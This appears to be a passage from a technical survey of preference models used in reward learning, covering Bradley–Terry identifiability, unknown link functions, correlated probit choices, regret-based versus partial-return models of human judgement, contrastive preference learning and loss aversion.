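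In one experiment, researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit, predicted 78.4% of the test comparisons correctly, while models trained on two safety-focused datasets predicted 74.0% and 74.8%. The safety datasets had larger typical reward gaps than SHP, but SHP's connectivity to the test set was more than four times as high as theirs. This suggests that connectivity may help, but its effect can't be separated from that of topic similarity with only four datasets. The test labels also came from another reward model.

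The scale of the utility gaps comes entirely from the noise that the developer assumes. The same 75% choice rate corresponds to a gap of 1.10 under the standard logistic link and 0.67 under the standard probit. A change of scale need not affect training, since $\beta$ can offset it. Kallus shows that this happens automatically if the developer sets a limit on the policy's average drift from the reference policy and adjusts $\beta$ to meet it.

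### A curved utility or a different choice rule

Standard training pushes a language model towards the answers with the highest reward, even if labellers prefer them only narrowly. Xiao and colleagues want the model to give each answer as often as people would choose it, and they derive a regularizer (a term added to the reward during training) that achieves this for the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer lists. They then generalise the preference model by replacing the exponential with any positive, increasing function $g$. If two answers have utilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, labellers pick the first with probability

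$$\frac{g(r_1)}{g(r_1) + g(r_2)}.$$

This formula is Bradley–Terry with $s = \log g(r)$ as the utility, since $g(r) = e^s$.

Suppose $g(r) = r^2$ and two answers have utilities 3 and 1. Then the better answer wins 9 times in 10. A Bradley–Terry judge with utilities $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and $\ln 1 = 0$ would also choose it 9 times in 10. The link is logistic for every $g$, and changing $g$ only changes the curve that relates $r$ to the log-odds.

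Xiao and colleagues leave open which $g$ best captures human preferences. Developers cannot determine this from comparisons as long as the reward model can assign any number to any answer. After fitting the Bradley–Terry utility $s$, a developer could take any $g$ that covers all the positive numbers, set $r = g^{-1}(e^{s})$, and reproduce every choice probability exactly. Asking labellers to pick the best of ten answers wouldn't help, because the generalised model for lists also divides each answer's $g(r)$ by the sum over the list. If one $g$ did fit held-out judgements better than another, it would probably be because its version of $r$ was easier for the network to learn.

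The choice of $g$ can still affect the trained model through the regularizer. For a general $g$, the policy that maximises the regularized objective is $\pi(y \mid x) = g(r(x,y) + c(x))$, where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, provided that every answer keeps some probability. With an exponential $g$, adding $c(x)$ multiplies every term by the same factor, so the policy matches the labellers. With other functions, it generally matches them only if the values of $g(r)$ already sum to one over all the answers to a prompt. If $g(r) = r$ and two answers have rewards 1 and 3, labellers choose the better one 75% of the time, but the trained policy produces it every time. Rewards of 0.25 and 0.75 describe the same labellers and lead to a policy that produces the better answer 75% of the time. Both pairs of rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so the developer would have to normalise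 the rewards before training to make the policy match the labellers.

Choices can help select $g$ only when something else fixes $r$. Suppose a developer stipulates that $r$ is the number of correct facts in an answer, and labellers compare answers with one, two and four facts. With $g(r) = r$, the odds are 2 to 1 both for two facts against one and for four against two. With an exponential $g$, they are 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, so the choice rates would distinguish the two functions. But in effect this tests how utility grows with the number of facts. Loss aversion, which changes the slope of utility at a reference point, raises the same difficulty.

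Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study a utility of this restricted kind, a weighted sum of known features, under a general link that includes the logistic and the probit. They distinguish predicting which of two options has the higher utility from recovering the weights. When judges make no errors, prediction is fairly easy and requires a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features. But they show that for many data sources the weights cannot be recovered even without noise. For example, if the better answer in every pair is both more accurate and more polite, any positive weights on accuracy and politeness predict every choice correctly. Comparing an accurate but curt answer with a vague but polite one would narrow down the weights. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner who can choose its own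 pairs can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

Noise can help a developer recover weights. A judge who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so information about the size of the difference comes from the errors. If the link is known, even pairs in which one answer wins on both features would identify the weights, as long as the features differ in varying proportions. But close pairs require a great many judgements. When labellers favour one answer 50.1% of the time, its lead takes about a million judgements to reach two standard errors.

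### Separating utility from an unknown link

The problem looks worse if the link is unknown. Suppose each prompt has only two possible answers, and on three prompts labellers prefer the better answer 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. A logistic link gives utility gaps between the answers of 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. A linear link that reaches certainty at a gap of 1 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both sets of gaps fit the data perfectly, and so does any other set in the same order, given a suitable link.

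A third answer to the same prompt adds a constraint, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Kallus uses this to prove that comparisons can identify utility gaps, up to a single unit of measurement, without any knowledge of the link. Suppose that two models have different utilities and different links but predict the same choice rate for every pair. Let $m$ be the function that converts a gap in one model into the corresponding gap in the other. It must be increasing, because a higher choice rate means a larger gap in both. If A leads B by $u$ and B leads C by $v$ in the original model, then A leads C by $u+v$. In the other model the two steps are $m(u)$ and $m(v)$, so A leads C by $m(u) + m(v)$. Converting the gap between A and C directly gives $m(u+v)$, and therefore

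$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Setting $v = u$ shows that $m$ doubles when the gap doubles, so it also halves when the gap halves, and the same proportionality holds for quarters, eighths and all their multiples. Because these multiples lie arbitrarily close together and $m$ is increasing, $m$ must be a straight line through zero, $m(u) = au$. The two models can therefore differ only in their unit and in the constant for each prompt.

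The three-way comparisons provide a scale for measuring utility gaps. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, and let the gap that produces 73% be one unit. The rate at which they prefer A to C, say 88%, then corresponds to two units, whatever the link is. A pair from another prompt with a rate of 80% must have a gap between one and two units. If two equal steps of 62% elsewhere in the data add up to a gap of 73%, then 62% corresponds to half a unit. If a full step and a half step together give 82%, that rate corresponds to 1.5 units, and the gap for the pair at 80% must be between 1 and 1.5 units. Smaller steps would narrow the range further.

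Kallus's richness condition ensures that the comparisons cover reward gaps of every size in range. Take any reward function that the model class can express, any gap $u$ within its range, and any sufficiently small gap $v$ such that $u+v$ is also in range. There must be a prompt with three answers in which the first leads the second by $u$ and the second leads the third by $v$, and the data source must be able to produce all three pairs. Small steps $v$ are enough because larger gaps are sums of smaller ones. Three answers spaced exactly one unit apart do not meet the condition by themselves, since they provide only gaps of one and two units. Isolated pairs fail it completely, because no pair of gaps ever adds up to a third. As Kallus notes, they show only that $m$ treats the two directions alike, so that $m(-u) = -m(u)$.

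The condition concerns the comparisons that could occur, which may be many more than the sample contains. Suppose every prompt in a dataset appears once, with two answers sampled from a language model. No labeller sees all three pairings of three answers to the same prompt, but the source could produce them, so the dataset may satisfy the condition. With a finite sample, the reward model has to fill in the missing comparisons by generalising from similar prompts. A dataset that always pairs a human-written answer with a model-written one would not satisfy the condition, because any three answers include two of the same kind, which are never compared. Loops of four comparisons can still impose a similar constraint on such a dataset, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

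The theorem also assumes that a single link governs every prompt. If labellers are noisier on some prompts than on others, a utility scale built on one prompt has the wrong unit for another. When the assumption holds, the unit and the constants are still not fixed, but this doesn't affect a policy trained with a fixed drift budget. A developer could in principle find the best policy without assuming a link, and Kallus builds learning methods on that basis.

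### When Bradley–Terry can represent the data

Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset and assume nothing about a judge. For each pair of answers, the winners and losers in the dataset imply a rate at which one beats the other. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these rates if and only if each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be given a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The reward is then $\log h(x,y)$.

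One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the winner and the loser independently, from two separate distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward then becomes

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose that polite emails make up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers, while curt emails make up 10% of the winners and 30% of the losers. A polite winner is paired with a curt loser in 9% of the draws, and a curt winner with a polite loser in 1%. The odds that a polite email beats a curt one are therefore 9 to 1, which matches the odds implied by rewards of $\ln 3$ for polite emails and $-\ln 3$ for curt ones.

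No one had to judge anything in this example, and developers create similar data when they label a strong model's answers "good" and a weak model's answers "bad". Bradley–Terry then describes the data exactly, but the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce an answer. If the strong model writes longer answers, length will raise the reward even if no reader prefers it. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the data came from people comparing noisy utilities.

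Pukdee and colleagues suggest diagnosing misspecification by checking whether winners and losers are independent. They warn about datasets in which someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. If the edited version always wins, no finite reward gap can represent the result. But independence is too strict as a general test. When a labeller who follows Bradley–Terry compares two sampled answers, a mediocre answer wins mostly against bad ones, so the winner and loser are dependent even though the model is right. A more direct test is whether the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

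If no Bradley–Terry model can represent the data, training still converges on the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice rate and the predicted one, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Which model is closest by this measure therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect. Suppose that labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts a 50% choice rate for every pair. If the data leave out the pair C and A, the best fit predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, although the true rate is 30%.

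Learned rewards can converge as the dataset grows even when the preference model is wrong, so convergence does not show that the model is right. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues generated one set of preferences from a Bradley–Terry model and another that violated the model but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the second. The predicted choice rates ended up off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

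### Correlated noise and choices among three

Kallus's argument requires the same noise distribution for every pair. Thurstone's general model is looser and allows an answer's noise to correlate with that of similar answers. For example, people who like one formal email more than average may like other formal emails more as well. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, examine this correlated probit model, in which the utilities of all the answers follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$. The probability of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ is

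$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}.$$

Choices cannot reveal the overall scale of the utilities, or a random amount added equally to every answer, so both are fixed by convention. Even then, with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances provably produce the same pairwise choice rates. Counting the unknowns suggests why, since three answers leave four free numbers after the conventions but give only three pairwise rates. In the simplest case, where all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations.

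Pairwise choices cannot determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the means in this model either. Suppose that labellers prefer A to B 84% of the time, B to C 84% of the time and A to C 97.7% of the time. If $s_{ij} = 1$ for every pair, these rates fit a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 1 between B and C. Gaps of 2 and 1 fit equally well if $s_{ij}$ is 2 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 1.5 for A and C. The choices determine only the order of the means, because in any pair the answer with the higher mean is preferred more than half the time.

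Choices among three answers supply the missing information. Suppose the utilities of two formal emails and one informal email have equal means and variances, and the utilities of the formal emails have a correlation of 0.9. Each pair then splits evenly, but when people choose from all three, the informal email gets 45% of the choices and each formal one gets 27.5%. If the noise were independent, each email would get a third.

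Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of this kind, together with the pairwise rates, identify every mean and covariance in the model. The rate at which people prefer B to C, minus the rate at which they pick B from all three, is the proportion who rank A first, B second and C third. Repeating this for the other orderings gives the probability of each of the six rankings. Once the shared shift is removed, the utilities of three answers lie in a plane, which the lines of equal utility divide into six slices, one for each ranking. Only one normal distribution, up to scale, puts the right probability in each slice. With more than three answers, the distributions for overlapping triples must match on the pairs they share, which puts all the triples on a common scale.

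The result assumes that the noise is normal, and it requires more work from labellers than a simple comparison does. Some developers already collect suitable data, since every ranking by InstructGPT's labellers contains choices among three responses, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the pairs from these rankings.

### What a fitted reward means

A reward gap of 2 can mean quite different things depending on which assumptions hold.

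| Assumption | What comparisons identify | Meaning of a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Gaps | Log-odds of 2, so the better answer wins 88% of the time |
| Probit link | Gaps | Two standard deviations of the noise difference, so the better answer wins 97.7% of the time |
| One unknown link, rich comparisons | Ratios of gaps | Twice as large as a gap of 1, with no choice rate attached until someone estimates the link |
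| One unknown link, isolated pairs | The order of the gaps | Larger than a gap of 1 |
| Correlated probit, pairs only | The order of the answers | The first answer has the higher mean utility |

How much a developer needs to know about the reward depends on how they use it. A developer who samples several answers and keeps the best needs only their order. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it also depends on the ratios of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that alternates evenly between the worst and best answers averages 1.5, which is better than always giving the middle one. If the middle answer had a reward of 2.5 instead, always giving it would be better, although the order of the answers would be the same. To predict how often people will prefer one answer to another, the developer also needs the link function.

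## Judging by rewards collected or by regret

So far each option has been a single answer with one utility. People also compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot or a game-playing agent, and a preference model must then calculate each clip's utility from what happens at each step. The usual method adds up the rewards the agent collects during the clip. The main alternative measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones available.

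### Partial return and regret

Researchers call such a clip a segment. Let a segment $\tau$ run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, with an action $a_t$ and a reward $r_t$ at each step. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards:

$$\text{return}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t .$$

Regret requires two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward an agent in state $s$ can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

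$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

A best action adds nothing to this sum, and any other action adds a positive amount. The utility is minus the regret, and the studies below put both kinds of utility through the logistic link. If every action has a predictable result, the values of the intermediate states cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\text{return}(\tau) + V^*(s_n)\big).$$

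A judge who follows this formula counts both the rewards the agent collects and how much better or worse its position is at the end than at the start.

For example, a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the task. It starts four moves away. On one path it drives three cells towards the destination, losing 3 points and ending one move away. On the other it drives three cells in the opposite direction and picks up a coin worth 1 point, losing 2 points overall and ending seven moves away. The second path's partial return is 1 point higher, so the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

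Judging by regret reverses the ranking. The best possible total from the start is $50 - 4 = 46$. The first path has collected $-3$ and can still earn 49, for a total of 46, so its regret is 0. The second has collected $-2$ and can still earn 43, for a total of 41, so its regret is 5. With a gap of 5, the model predicts people will prefer the first path 99.3% of the time.

The two formulas for regret disagree when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, and the first formula gives it the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. A judge who used the second formula would prefer the winning ticket to the losing one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the second formula as a separate model called change in expected return.

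### Which model predicts people's choices

The main evidence that people judge by regret comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. According to the instructions, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick road, while coins added $1 and roadblocks took $1 away. After some practice games, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers and removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

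Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every path and check which predicted the judgements better. They fitted only a scaling factor and measured the average log-loss on held-out judgements. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model gave the recorded choice a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Neither model predicted the judgements very well, but part of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

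Within each group of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the path that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is fairly direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards on the path itself. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome.

The regret model also led to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues split the human judgements into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for that reward. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With roughly 18 to 91 judgements per set, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more,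 both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies still usually scored slightly higher. They had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random driving.

Regret is harder to compute because $V^*$ depends on the reward, which is still being learned. Knox and colleagues approximated it by precomputing how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick road, a set of candidate policies would collect. They could then estimate a state's value under any candidate reward from the policies that did best under that reward. This was slower than adding up rewards, and the loss was unstable during training.

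The regret model also assumes that the judge can recognise the best action, which even an expert may be unable to do in a complicated task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that includes an estimate of future reward but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works. Knox and colleagues chose a game in which bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is often hard to find, so their result does not depend on perfect judges. But that result comes from a single map without chance events, on which regret and change in expected return are identical.

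### What unlimited judgements would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask whether judgements made according to each model would contain enough information to learn from. They call a model identifiable if unlimited judgements on every pair of segments of a given length would reveal which policies are optimal. This is a weaker standard than recovering the utility gaps.

Regret meets this standard. A segment's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise, so the segments that no other segment beats are exactly the optimal ones. Together, they contain every action that an optimal policy could take in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the judgements must rank the same segments highest, so it must have the same optimal policies. The proof assumes only that the judge prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly when the regrets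 are equal, so it doesn't require a logistic link or any noise.

Partial return can fail in several ways. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A judge who compares outcomes by partial return and makes no errors prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These preferences therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Noise in the judge's choices would solve this particular problem, because we can then infer the size of the prize from how often the judge prefers each outcome.

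Noise does not help when the task can end early. If the compared segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparisons. The same comparisons therefore fit a van that loses 1 point per move, which should hurry to its destination, and a van that gains 1 point per move, which should drive around forever.

When a segment has only one step, partial return also gives no information about how much the judge discounts later rewards, because the segment contains none. Regret avoids both problems because it accounts for what would happen after the segment.

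### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems still assume partial return, and many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models add up some number $g(s,a)$ over the steps of a segment and pass the difference between the two sums through the link. Under partial return, $g$ is the reward. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage,

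$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is minus the regret of a single action. The training code is the same in both cases. If people judge by regret, a developer who thinks they have learned a reward has actually learned an approximation to the advantage.

In the delivery example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of $-2$ (ignoring the coin), although the true reward for both moves is $-1$. Training a van to maximise the sum of its advantages still works. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so no plan can total more than 0, and only plans made up entirely of best actions reach 0. The van may also learn faster, because each advantage immediately indicates whether the move was good. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on learned advantages than when trained on the true reward.

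Errors in the learned values can spoil this. Here too, the judgements do not determine the constant, so the learned advantages might all be 1.5 too high. A move towards the destination would then earn 1.5 and a move back would earn $-0.5$. The van could earn 1 point per round trip by going back and forth without ever arriving.

In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned values as rewards with taking the highest-valued action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict the better method by checking whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task was worth finishing. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for the extra steps, moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

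An advantage also depends on the environment in which people made their judgements. If a road closes, the reward for each move stays the same, but the best route changes and the advantages change with it. A learned advantage may be enough to route a van on the original map but misleading on a new one.

### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses the advantage on purpose. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, with weight $\alpha$. The optimal policy in this setting satisfies

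$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

They substitute this into the regret model. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the probability of preferring segment $\tau_1$ to segment $\tau_2$ becomes

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\tau_1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\tau_2} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

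As with DPO, a developer can fit the policy directly to the judgements. If a policy moves towards the goal 60% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, the summed log-probability of three steps towards the goal is $3\ln 3$ higher than that of three steps away. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy implicitly predicts that 84% of judges will prefer the first segment. The action probabilities must add up to one, so nobody can add a constant to all the advantages. This rules out the endless loops of the previous section. If people judge by regret, CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited data. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single step from the same starting point.

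With limited data, many policies fit the judgements equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore gave the rejected segment less weight, which favours actions that appear in the data, so the loss they used in practice is not exactly the likelihood of the regret model.

CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks with segments of 64 steps. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the simulation's state, it did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When it learned from images, on most tasks it did about as well as the main alternative, which learns a reward first, and it trained 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. A trained agent supplied the labels by estimating regret, so the experiment shows that CPL works when preferences follow regret, but it doesn't show whether people's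 preferences do.

The results with human judgements were mixed. CPL scored higher than the reward-learning method on three of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, but much lower on the fourth (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the fourth dataset followed preplanned rules instead of judging by regret. This is plausible, but the methods differ in several other ways, so the scores are weak evidence about how people judge.

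Later work has tended to adopt the regret model without testing it again on people. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human labels using the change in expected return, citing the delivery game. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) generates labels under both models. It fits a partial return model even to the labels based on regret, because the best policy stays the same.

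### Training people to judge as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their preferences would fit the model better, rather than changing the model. They used the delivery game again and compared three kinds of intervention with control groups. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

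| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Did judgements move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
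| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The groups were small, except in the first experiment. The significance tests probably overstate how certain the effects are, because they compared individual judgements, and judgements by the same person are not independent.

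Training people to judge by partial return made their judgements fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems described above. When people judge strictly by partial return, their judgements leave out information the developer needs about where a path leads.

Training in regret did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model, so the researchers suspect they were tired. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's judgements already fitted regret better than trained people's judgements fitted partial return. This supports the original finding that people lean towards regret by default.

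One objection is that this changes the labellers to suit the model. If a developer tells them what to consider, a better fit may show only that they followed instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their underlying reward into a choice, not the reward itself. That reasonably describes their experiments, where the researchers had taught everyone the same reward in advance, but it is harder to establish when labellers bring their own values. Someone who has learned to ignore what happens after a clip of a robot ends might stop reporting a danger they care about.

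But leaving the question alone does not make it neutral, because "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to the outcome or to the decision, and labellers may read it differently. Changing the wording can also have unexpected effects. In the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgement by change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. The objection therefore seems strongest against training that tells people to disregard something they value, and weakest against a question that makes clear whether to judge the decision or the result. A developer could also ask both questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that outcome judgements show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while decision judgements show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

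### Whole answers and multi-step agents

When labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, each segment is a single step from the same state. The value of that state cancels, and the gap in utility under the regret model is

$$Q^*(x,y_1) - Q^*(x,y_2).$$

The partial return model uses $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ instead. $r$ and $Q^*$ are equal if the conversation ends after the answer, but if it continues, $Q^*$ also includes the value of later turns. Under either model, a developer would fit the same numbers to the same comparisons, so the choice affects only what the numbers mean.

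The difference matters when a developer trains on whole conversations. Suppose the student with the late assignment asks for help, and one chatbot drafts an email straight away while another first asks why the assignment is late. The immediate draft is worth 2. The question is worth nothing by itself but leads to a draft worth 3. A labeller who looks ahead would score the question at 3 and prefer it. If the developer then adds up the scores over the conversation, the second chatbot gets 3 for the question and 3 for the draft, which counts the draft twice.

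Developers have usually trained on each answer separately and ignored later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that the partial return model gives no reason to do this in a conversation with several turns. Under the regret model it is correct, because the score for each answer already includes that answer's effect on the rest of the conversation.

When two runs of a many-step agent start from the same state, both finish, and involve no luck, regret and total reward rank them the same way. Comparing finished runs therefore makes the choice of model less important, but it also makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. The models give different rankings mainly for unfinished runs, such as one where a coding agent has found a bug but not yet fixed it.

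Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to step-by-step reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how its author will continue, and a weak author may go wrong after a promising start. They therefore define regret as $V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, the best possible result minus what $\mu$, the policy that wrote the solution, would achieve. In training, their method, RePO, uses the rest of the recorded solution to estimate this difference.

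On the MATH benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO solved 65.5% of problems. The same model trained with DPO solved 56.7% in one of the paper's comparisons and 63.7% in another, so the size of RePO's lead over DPO is uncertain. With KTO, which learns from good/bad labels and doesn't use regret, the model solved 67.4%. RePO did better than KTO on most tests with a smaller model, but worse on most of the maths tests with the 4-billion-parameter model.

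These experiments do not show whether people judge reasoning by regret, because the maths labels came from checking final answers and the general preference data was synthetic. In a further test, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding this data raised the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 5.2 points with DPO but slightly lowered it with RePO, which suggests that RePO already favoured complete solutions. Kim and colleagues assumed that people would also prefer complete solutions, but did not ask anyone to compare the two versions.

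## Loss-averse and reference-dependent utility

Regret compares what someone did with the best they could have done. People may also judge an outcome against what they expected or already had. They may mind falling short of that reference point more than they enjoy exceeding it, which is called loss aversion. Loss aversion is central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. It is a property of the utility rather than the link function, and it inspired a popular method for training language models on good/bad labels.

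### The value function and its estimates

In prospect theory, a person counts each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. A gain of $d$ and a loss of $d$ have the values

$$v(d) = d^{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(-d) = -\lambda\, d^{\alpha}.$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 makes each extra dollar of gain or loss matter less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates in 1992 were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, winning \$100 has a value of 57.5 and losing \$100 a value of $-129.5$. Someone who weighted heads and tails equally would want a prize of about \$251 before risking \$100 on a coin toss.

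The theory also has a weighting function, which gives rare events more weight than their probability. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves this function out when it applies the theory to language models, because people never see the probabilities with which a model produces its answers.

The original estimates came from 25 graduate students who considered money gambles. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) later combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean $\lambda$ of 1.96 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10). *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites two analyses with lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a $\lambda$ of 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found no significant loss aversion ($\lambda$ = 1.07) for lotteries that had equal-sized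 gains and losses and came in no particular order.

The dispute is partly about experimental design. If gains go up to \$40 and losses up to \$20, a \$10 loss is halfway up its range and a \$10 gain is a quarter of the way up, so the loss may look larger for that reason alone. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated a set of tasks that had shown loss aversion even for small amounts. They replicated the result with the original design, but not after removing features that treated gains and losses differently.

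There is less evidence from outside gambling. A meta-analysis of 33 studies of consumer brand choice estimated a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). Choosing a brand resembles labelling more than betting does, but it still involves spending money.

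### What loss aversion does to a comparison

The effect of loss aversion on pairwise choices depends on the reference point. The calculations below are derivations from the model, not experimental findings.

With loss aversion, the same one-point difference in score can produce different choice rates, depending on where the scores lie relative to the reference point. Suppose each answer has an underlying score, the labeller's reference point is fixed at a score of 0, $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2.25$ and the link is logistic. Two good answers with scores of 2 and 1 have utilities of 2 and 1, so labellers prefer the better one 73% of the time. Two bad answers with scores of $-1$ and $-2$ have utilities of $-2.25$ and $-4.5$. The utility gap is now 2.25, so labellers prefer the better one 90% of the time. If the scores are 0.5 and $-0.5$, the utilities are 0.5 and $-1.125$, the gap is 1.625 and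 the rate is 84%.

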